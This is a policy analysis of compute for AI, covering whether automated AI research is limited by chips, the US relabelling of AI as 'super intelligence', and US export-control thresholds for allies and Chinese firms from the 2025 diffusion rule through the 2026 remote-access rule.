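Even the lowest figure would be a large workforce if each copy could do the work of a skilled person day and night. R1 can't do that, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies would be less useful than a million people with different training and experience. But if a company trained an AGI on 200,000 chips, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same cluster as soon as training ended.

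### Automating AI research

AI systems that could do much of the work of AI researchers would matter even if they were not AGIs, because they could speed up the development of their successors. Eth and Davidson (2025) describe how each improvement could speed up the next in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Suppose researchers find a way to run these systems with half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many of them. If the next doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last one, it will take less time, and progress will accelerate without any new chips. If it takes more than twice as much research, progress will slow.

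OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on experiments and other research, which suggests that computing power is at least as scarce as researchers. This counts against the argument's assumption that a shortage of researchers limits progress.

Economists frame this question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers and computing have equal weight in a standard production formula, and the amount of research work increases 100-fold with no additional computing, output rises about 30-fold when the elasticity is 2. When it is 0.5, output only doubles, because the additional researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

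In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model it was about 2.6, which means researchers could easily replace computing. In a second model, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models, it was about zero, which means researchers could hardly replace computing at all. Four companies are too few to show which model is right.

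Some evidence suggests that experiments do need to be large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with scale, so a researcher with only a few chips might have underestimated it.

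A developer with 200,000 GB300s would have to divide them between running AI researchers and running their experiments. If it used 10% of the chips to run the large model from the table, it would have about 47,000 AI researchers, with fewer than four chips each for experiments. If it used the same 10% to run R1-sized models on short texts, it would have 4.7 million, with about a twenty-fifth of a chip each. More researchers could still help by designing better experiments and finding mistakes before a run starts, but most could not test their ideas at a useful scale. A company that automated its research would therefore probably want more chips.

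### "Super intelligence" in American rules

In AI research, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean all AI. Donald Trump called for the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name was already a technical term.

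A week later Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with the new terms in reports, websites and other official documents, but leaves statutes and earlier regulations as they are. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that SI takes over the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition mentions neither a level of ability nor an amount of compute, and Trump had already used it in an order on AI in January 2025.

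The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the new vocabulary in November. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", the kinds of chips that BIS had previously associated with AI. The rule also abolished the 2025 control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes that control as covering "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights", although BIS introduced it as a control on AI model weights.

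In the rule, the term "super intelligence" (SI) implies little about a system's ability. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which it defines as "SI tools" that rank or suggest products and content, so a program that recommends shoes in an online shop can count as super intelligence. Where the rule sets a threshold, it measures the processing performance of chips rather than what a model can do.

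The legal meaning could still change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI and assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Changing the statute would take an act of Congress.

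## Limits for allies and partners: the 2025 caps and the 200,000-chip draft

The draft rule of early 2026 was the US government's second attempt in just over a year to limit how many AI chips friendly countries could buy. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, is much better documented because BIS published the full text and some of the reasoning behind its numbers. The Trump administration refused to enforce the first rule and withdrew the draft, so neither had any lasting effect.

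### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer. BIS keeps a list of controlled products, and its regulations specify which ones need a licence for which destinations. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer, applies to BIS and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use.

Exporters can send some shipments without applying for a licence if they meet the conditions of a "licence exception". For other shipments, the regulations set a default decision on the application. Under a "presumption of approval", officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the exporter makes an unusually good case. The controls also apply after the first sale, so a buyer may need a new licence to send the chips to another country or transfer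 them to another company in the same country.

Before 2025, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever its data centre was. Shipments to most American allies did not require a licence.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and many go from Asia to the buyer without ever entering the United States. American law reaches them through the "foreign direct product" rule. In the version that BIS (2025) issued with the AI Diffusion Rule, American export controls apply to a foreign-made advanced chip in either of two cases:

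- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The factory, or a major component of it, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

Chip designers rely on American design software, and chip factories rely on American machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip in the world. The new version applied to chips going to any country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that BIS has expanded these rules much faster than its ability to enforce them outside the United States.

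### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how hard the licence was to get.

- **Listed allies:** the United States itself, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there in unlimited numbers under a licence exception.
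- **Embargoed countries:** China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others. BIS would presumptively deny applications for the most powerful chips.
- **Capped countries:** everyone else, including Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia, and EU members such as Poland and Portugal.

The capped group included both close American partners and countries that Washington suspected of letting chips through to China. According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed these countries hadn't yet adopted export controls on AI chips and computing power like those of the listed allies.

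The limits depended on a company's home country as well as the location of its data centre. A Singaporean company building in Germany couldn't use the exception for listed allies, and BIS would treat a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan as Chinese. BIS took home country into account because it had found Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls.

### How many chips a capped country could buy

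BIS set the limits in TPP, the measure of chip performance used in export law. Each limit works out to a round number of H100s, which have about 15,800 TPP each, or far fewer GB300s, which have about 60,000 TPP each. The last column shows how much training that many H100s could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
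| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 | 5 × 10^24 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| One country with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

BIS would presume approval for exports up to the country limit and refuse those beyond it. All ordinary buyers in the country shared the limit of 50,000 chips, but chips exported before 2025 and the small orders in the first row didn't count toward it. A government could double the limit by giving Washington assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as agreements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

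Approved companies could get their own limits on top of a country's 50,000 chips, although people often described that figure as a limit on all the chips in the country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that becomes a "national validated end user". Once approved, the company has its own limit, and its new chips no longer count against the country's. Two such companies in Malaysia could therefore have owned up to 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 for everyone else.

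An approved company's limit rose in steps from 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 to 120,000 a year later and 320,000 at the start of 2027. Like the threshold in the 2026 draft, the limit applied to each company separately in each country, so a company operating in two countries needed a separate approval for each, with its own limit.

Approval came with conditions. A data centre could not have windows in its server areas, and it needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm that would bring a response within 15 minutes. The company had to remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, report its chip inventory twice a year, and show that it could verify the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay would be a sign that someone had moved the chips.

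Companies from the listed allies could instead apply for "universal" status, which let them build in capped countries without a separate approval for each. They could put no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the listed allies and no more than 7% in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India, and more as it grew. The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent in American export law for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

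### Limits on training and on model weights

The limit on chip numbers alone would not have prevented frontier training in the capped countries. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would take about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for BIS controls on unpublished model weights. An approved company with 320,000 H100s could do it in little more than a week.

BIS therefore also restricted what approved companies could do with their chips. They needed its permission to train a model above the threshold in a capped country, or to rent chips anywhere to a customer from a capped country for training one. They could still run models for their customers, and they could adapt an existing frontier model if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in its original training. An approved data centre with 320,000 chips could have trained the largest models of the time,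 but these rules would in effect have limited it to inference and smaller models.

BIS also controlled model weights, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS considered evasion a greater danger with weights than with chips, because a copy can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. Companies based in the listed allied countries could store controlled weights abroad in secure facilities, except in the embargoed countries. BIS would presumptively deny license applications for companies based anywhere else. Another foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies had trained abroad on controlled chips.

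BIS exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, so the threshold would rise as developers released better open models. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025) describes a leaked earlier draft in which BIS reasoned that, for now, the economic and social benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks.

### Why BIS chose those numbers

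BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the whole scheme by the dangers of advanced models. It relied on intelligence assessments that such models could support military uses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. These dangers don't explain why BIS set the limits at particular numbers.

The White House gave a practical reason for the smallest limit, saying that most chip orders were for fewer than 1,700 advanced GPUs, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with clearly harmless purposes. It said the limit of 50,000 was enough for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, but did not show how it had calculated this.

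BIS gave a technical reason only for the approved companies' limits. It set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. BIS quoted Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, as saying the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries.

Each limit was meant to lag the leading cluster by a year, so the schedule implies a forecast of that cluster's size. The limit of 120,000 H100s for early 2026 suggests that BIS expected the leading cluster to be about that size in early 2025, and the limit for early 2027 suggests that it expected about 320,000 in early 2026. The first forecast was too low, because Colossus already had 200,000 chips by March 2025. The second looks more accurate if one counts only the chips in a single training run. OpenAI reportedly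 trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which would equal about 380,000 H100s in TPP if they match the GB300. But whole sites grew much faster, and the limits for approved companies would have fallen far behind them.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* offers another explanation for the country limits. American officials can't check every data centre, so the rule would reduce the total flow of chips and leave fewer spare chips that could reach China. On this view, it matters less whether 50,000 chips can train a particular model, and a limit of 40,000 or 60,000 could have worked about as well.

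### The decision not to enforce the rule

Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. It said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*) and placed heavy burdens on companies. BIS also objected that the rule damaged relations with countries it had reduced to "second-tier" status (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*).

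The affected governments and companies had made much the same complaints. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. A spokesman for the European Commission said that EU countries were "not a security risk" and should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule had split the EU's single market by putting only ten of the 27 members on the list of allies.

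Nvidia and AMD argued that buyers would turn to Chinese chips. Transformer had called this unlikely in January, because Chinese chips were much worse and China couldn't make enough even for its own developers. It cited Konstantin Pilz's finding that none of the 50 leading AI clusters used them. That answers the objection for 2025, but the rule was supposed to last until at least 2027, and by then Chinese manufacturers could have had more to sell. The Huawei chips at Wuhu show that clusters of nearly 90,000 chips are now possible inside China, but they are little evidence about exports.

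In May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule, and many reports described this as rescinding it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS promised to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months the regulations contained limits that nobody enforced.

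### The 2026 draft, tier by tier

On 26 February 2026, the promised replacement reached the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews new regulations. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* describes a 129-page document, the sixth version BIS had written. BIS never issued it, so its contents are known only from press reports.

Reporters agree on the main steps. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the plan, define the tiers by number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* specifies that these are GB300s owned or run by one company in one country. The table combines the two accounts and shows how much training the largest deployment in each tier could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

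| GB300s | Reported conditions | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A licence with a quick review, or an exemption with conditions | 8 × 10^24 |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the host government | 8 × 10^26 |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export officials as well | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Above 200,000 | Talks between governments, with investment in American AI, security guarantees or both | no upper limit reported |

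Even in the smallest tier, the licence exemption required the exporter to monitor the chips after delivery and the buyer to run the anti-clustering software. Tom's Hardware reports that buyers deploying more than 1,000 chips would need the Commerce Department's approval before they could apply for a licence, and would have to disclose their business activities. It mentions inspections for all deployments above 1,000 chips, while Alper and Nellis mention them for deployments of up to 200,000 chips.

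The two accounts also disagree about the top tier. Alper and Nellis write that officials were considering investment in American AI data centres "or security guarantees" as a condition. According to Tom's Hardware and Bloomberg's original report, the host country would have to provide both. The difference matters because a friendly government might readily promise to protect the chips but be unable or unwilling to invest billions of dollars in American data centres. The Commerce Department's public statement doesn't settle which account is right. The department wrote that it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

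The UAE had to match its spending on chips with an equal investment in the United States. If every country had to do the same, a buyer of 200,000 GB300s, whose data centre would cost roughly $15.5 to 17 billion, would have to raise that amount again. Tom's Hardware calculated that such a rule would make chips twice as expensive, but this overstates the cost because the buyer would own the American investment. The buyer would lose only whatever extra return the money could have earned elsewhere, though raising it would also be difficult.

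The draft's line of 200,000 chips is much higher than the 2025 rule's top limit of 320,000 for an approved company, because the draft counts GB300s and the 2025 rule counts H100s, which are slower. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 200,000 GB300s come to 2.4 times that limit, and by 8-bit speed to 1.6 times. Had the 2025 rule been in force when the draft became public in March 2026, it would have allowed an approved company only 120,000 H100s at that point, about a sixth of the draft's line in TPP.

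The larger change was in who needed permission and whether buyers could exceed the limits. Under the 2025 rule, a German company could buy any number of chips for use in Germany, while a Polish company would face limits. The draft treated both alike, so the German company would need its government's assurances to buy more than 1,000 GB300s. For countries that had faced caps, the draft set no fixed maximum. A buyer could get 300,000 chips if its government agreed to the terms, whereas under the 2025 rule officials would have refused an ordinary application once the country had used up its allocation.

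The reports don't make clear whether the draft's tiers were based on the number of chips or their total computing power. Tom's Hardware describes the tiers as "tied to computing capacity", which suggests that the GB300 was the reference chip and that a buyer of slower chips could have had more of them. If the draft simply counted chips, it would have treated 200,000 H100s the same as 200,000 GB300s, although the H100s have about two-fifths of the training speed.

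### One company, one country: the case of Nscale

The words "owned by one company, in one country" matter a great deal, as a plan by Nscale, a British data-centre company, shows. In October 2025, the company announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s at four sites in the United States and Europe, although the announced numbers add up to slightly less.

| Site | GB300s | Under the 2026 draft | Under the 2025 rule |
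|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 | outside the rule | outside the rule |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Norwegian assurances | no limit |
| Loughton, England | 23,000 | British assurances | no limit |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | Portuguese assurances | limited |

None of these sites would have come near the draft's top tier. Chips for use in Texas are not exports, and the other three sites are in different countries. Nscale would have needed assurances from three governments, but none of those governments would have had to negotiate over investment. Even if Nscale had put all the chips in Norway, the total of 191,600 would have been just below 200,000. Another 10,000 chips would have added only about 5% to the computing power, but Norway would then have had to negotiate with Washington.

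Microsoft's plan to use the chips also would not have affected the count. Microsoft could have bought 150,000 GB300s for a data centre next to Nscale's in Narvik without either owner reaching the line. Nscale's project was a joint venture with the Norwegian company Aker, so a legal text would have had to specify whether its chips counted as Nscale's.

The 2025 rule would have caused difficulty at the smallest site, in Portugal, which was not on the list of allies as Norway and Britain were. The site's 12,600 GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, come to 756 million TPP, or 96% of what all ordinary buyers in Portugal could have imported by the end of 2027. As a British company, Nscale could have applied for universal status instead. That status would have limited its chips in Portugal to 7% of its total, and this plan puts 6.6% there.

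The 2025 limits would therefore have put pressure on a site with one-sixteenth as many chips as the draft's top threshold, while the whole plan would have stayed below that threshold. The draft would still have meant more work for governments, because even Britain and Norway would have had to give assurances.

### The missing reason for 200,000

Neither Alper and Nellis nor Tom's Hardware gives a reason for the figure of 200,000, and the Commerce Department's statement, as they quote it, contains no numbers. By contrast, BIS explained in 2025 that it intended the approved companies' limits to trail the frontier by a year.

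There are several possible explanations for the 200,000-chip threshold. Colossus, the best-known AI cluster at the time, had reached that size a year before the draft. The same number of GB300s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, so the drafters may have chosen it to mark out clusters capable of frontier training. Or they may simply have doubled the tier below, since 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 are all round numbers. These are outsiders' interpretations, and nothing in the reported draft connects the threshold to a particular model or training run, or to AGI.

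The conditions give a little more evidence about why the line was drawn. Inspections and security guarantees make sense if the concern is that chips will end up in China or that someone will steal a model. Investment in American data centres does nothing to protect chips in another country, so if the top tier did require it, security was not the only purpose of the line.

### Reactions and withdrawal

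Saif Khan was a national security official under Biden and now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government stop chips from reaching China and make the construction of the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" because they applied to the whole world, which made him suspect that the administration wanted them more as leverage over allies than for security.

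People in the industry disliked the draft for a different reason. One told Axios it was essentially "diffusion 2.0", a return to the system that chip companies had fought a year earlier. The Commerce Department denied this on 5 March, calling the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and saying it would not bring it back. Both had a point, since the draft dropped the fixed caps and, according to Alper and Nellis, didn't cover model weights, but it kept worldwide licensing and burdened allies that the Biden rule had spared.

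The most serious opposition came from inside the government. A senior White House official told Axios that the draft didn't reflect what Trump had said about export controls or his administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with the draft itself, which was a sixth version, ran to 129 pages and, according to Axios, could not have left the Commerce Department without Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) also reports that BIS had submitted it to OMB as a final rule.

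The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after submitting it. OMB's website listed the rule as withdrawn but gave no explanation, Bloomberg Government reported. An official told Freifeld (2026) of Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global leadership in AI with national security. The objections that White House staff had made to Axios a few days earlier support this account.

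### What replaced the draft

Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. Under a July 2025 executive order, it promotes the sale of complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Fudan University describes it as a separate initiative that ran in parallel with the BIS rule. The program is part of the administration's effort to sell more chips, which the White House official had said the draft worked against.

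BIS issued its next major chip rule on 16 November 2026. The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries, but it also directly affects some American partners. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries for which exporters need a licence. BIS sees a higher than normal risk in these five that chips will be passed on illegally. Chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS can add more countries.

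For Malaysia, the exemption makes the buyer's nationality more important than the size of the data centre. An American cloud company can bring in 200,000 GB300s without a licence if it files its reports, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for a much smaller order.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and set no new limit on how many chips an ally may buy. No general replacement for allies seems to have appeared by December 2026. A company in Germany or Japan can again buy 200,000 GB300s for its own use without an American licence or negotiations by its government. This holds as long as the company isn't owned by one from an embargoed country and doesn't rent significant computing power to one.

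## Limits for China: rented computing power and smaller thresholds

A German company that owned 200,000 GB300s would need an American licence if it rented slightly more than 200 of them to Chinese companies. It could use the rest itself without one. Under the withdrawn draft, partner governments would have had to negotiate at 200,000 chips. A limit meant to keep computing power away from a rival has to be far lower, because the rival can freely use whatever falls below it.

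The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit on renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

### How Chinese companies use chips abroad

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia sends its software and training data there over a network, runs the job, and downloads the finished weights, so no chip enters China. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the text didn't expressly mention renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese companies appeared to be able to rent the chips they couldn't buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became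 some of the largest importers of AI chips.

Leading Chinese developers have used this route. Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. The White House made this public, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, later cited it in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced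 AI Chips*, 2026).

### What 12 million TPP can train

The new licence requirement applies to chips for any data centre outside the United States that gives the covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the performance measure used in export law. Covered companies are those with headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so the limit corresponds to

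12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

A GB300 has about 60,000 TPP, so 200,000 of them have 12 billion, a thousand times the limit of 12 million. The National Law Review uses a lower figure of 54,000 TPP per chip, which makes the total 900 times the limit. The choice of figure could decide whether a small data centre needs a licence. Three racks of 72 chips have 13.0 million TPP at the higher figure, which is over the limit, and 11.7 million at the lower one, which is under it.

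In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 758 H100s do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. The table shows how long they would need to train some well-known models, using the same training compute estimates as before.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, pretraining only | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | about 2 years |
| GPT-4.5, middle estimate | 2.6 × 10^26 | about 27 years |
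| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 53 years |

A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could therefore pretrain a model like R1, but not one close to the size of the leading models of 2026. If it rented GB300s instead, it would get about a third less training for the same TPP, because TPP counts their 4-bit speed.

The limit also covers inference, where 12 million TPP can do more than in training. At the speed Nvidia measured for R1 on short texts, 200 GB300s could handle about 46,500 conversations at once. That is a substantial commercial service, though small for a company with many millions of users.

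In the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule, BIS justifies the limit in general terms, saying that this much computing power can be used to train or run advanced models. It fears such models could help China and the other embargoed countries develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. This is a reason to have a limit, but it would equally justify one of 6 million or 24 million TPP.

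The limit is low by earlier standards. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence. WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed the new limit. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s need little more than one megawatt at the original Colossus's power use per chip.

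A low threshold is harder to evade because a developer would have to split its work into very small pieces. To get the equivalent of 200,000 GB300s, it would need a thousand separate suppliers, each providing just under the limit.

### Whose access counts

The rule measures the computing power that a data centre provides to covered companies, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, but a site with 800 would exceed the limit if it rented them all to Chinese customers. The draft for partners counted what one company owned in one country, so it would have missed both arrangements.

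Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers would together exceed the limit.

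It is less clear what happens if a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. The sites might form a unified whole if the developer connects them for one training run, but they don't seem to if it runs separate experiments at each. The distinction could matter because experiments, inference and much of reinforcement learning can run on separate sites.

BIS also applies a test with no minimum number of chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads the 2023 rule to mean that a data centre is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, exporting 500 H100s to a Malaysian data centre that will rent 300 of them to one Chinese company would require a licence, even though 300 H100s are well below 12 million TPP.

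Covered companies can still get around both tests by renting chips in American data centres. The rule doesn't prevent this because the chips haven't been exported. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the government will clarify this point.

### Customer checks and the exemption for recommendations

A chip seller usually doesn't know who will rent its product, so before a sale BIS requires it to find out how the data centre screens customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

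The checks also cover intermediaries. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, the computing power it uses counts toward the limit. A chip also remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, no matter how small a share of the server's value it represents.

The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre in Japan bought 5,000 GB300s for local customers and two years later wanted to rent 300 of them to a Chinese developer, the operator would need a licence, even though the chips would stay where they were and the original sale was lawful. American operators abroad are not exempt.

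The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only to computing power used for nothing else, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that systems designed or used to generate new content don't qualify. ByteDance, for example, could presumably rent chips in Malaysia to choose which videos TikTok shows, but would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot. The same chips can do either job, so someone has to check which software they run.

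Above the limit, BIS decides licence applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, so the requirement is weaker than a ban. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year, and the rule lists no factors for deciding them.

### Diversion through other countries

Renting is legal unless a rule forbids it. Diversion, which means passing the chips themselves to a forbidden buyer, was already illegal. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is meant to make diversion harder. It applies to any quantity and any use, except for chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent company.

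Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the four Asian countries had become hubs for chips that were on their way to China or rented by Chinese developers. He was less sure about Brazil, but suggested its growing computing capacity and weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business as possible reasons.

When deciding on a licence for one of the five countries, BIS considers how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates in enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Suppliers using the exemption for American companies must report each month what they shipped, how many chips, and to whom. The exemption doesn't lift the limit on renting, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent 300 GB300s to a Chinese customer.

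Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, under which exporters also need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain entities approved in advance. A company's standing with the US government therefore matters more there than the number of chips it orders.

### Selling H200s to China

Ten months before the rule on renting, BIS had made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Its rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200, an older chip with about 15,800 TPP, qualifies, so Chinese buyers could hope to get it in large numbers. The newest chip, the GB300, is far above the TPP limit, so they could not expect to get it.

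The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from the shipment. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad. It would consider an application to sell H200s to a company for use in Shanghai but would normally refuse to let the same company install them in Singapore.

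Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule doesn't give this limit as a number of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the maximum at almost 900,000, while Saif Khan, a former Biden official, estimated it at about two million.

Exporting 900,000 chips would require American shipments of 1.8 million, and exporting two million would require four million. The estimates may cover different products. The H100 and AMD's MI325X also fall below both performance limits, so a total for all eligible chips would be much larger than one for the H200 alone. The ceiling rises with every chip sold to an American customer. CNAS's figure is the safer estimate for H200s, and Khan's is better read as an upper bound for all eligible chips.

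Actual deliveries could be far smaller than either figure. BIS can refuse any application, and Chinese companies may prefer other chips or face pressure from their government to buy domestic ones.

Officials also reportedly considered limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips. The table compares these quantities with the rental limit, treating all the chips sold to China as H200s.

| Quantity | TPP | Multiple of the rental limit | FLOP in 90 days |
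|---|---|---|---|
| Rental limit (758 H100s) | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Reported cap per Chinese buyer (75,000 H200s) | 1.2 billion | about 100 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Top line of the draft for partners (200,000 GB300s) | 12 billion | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
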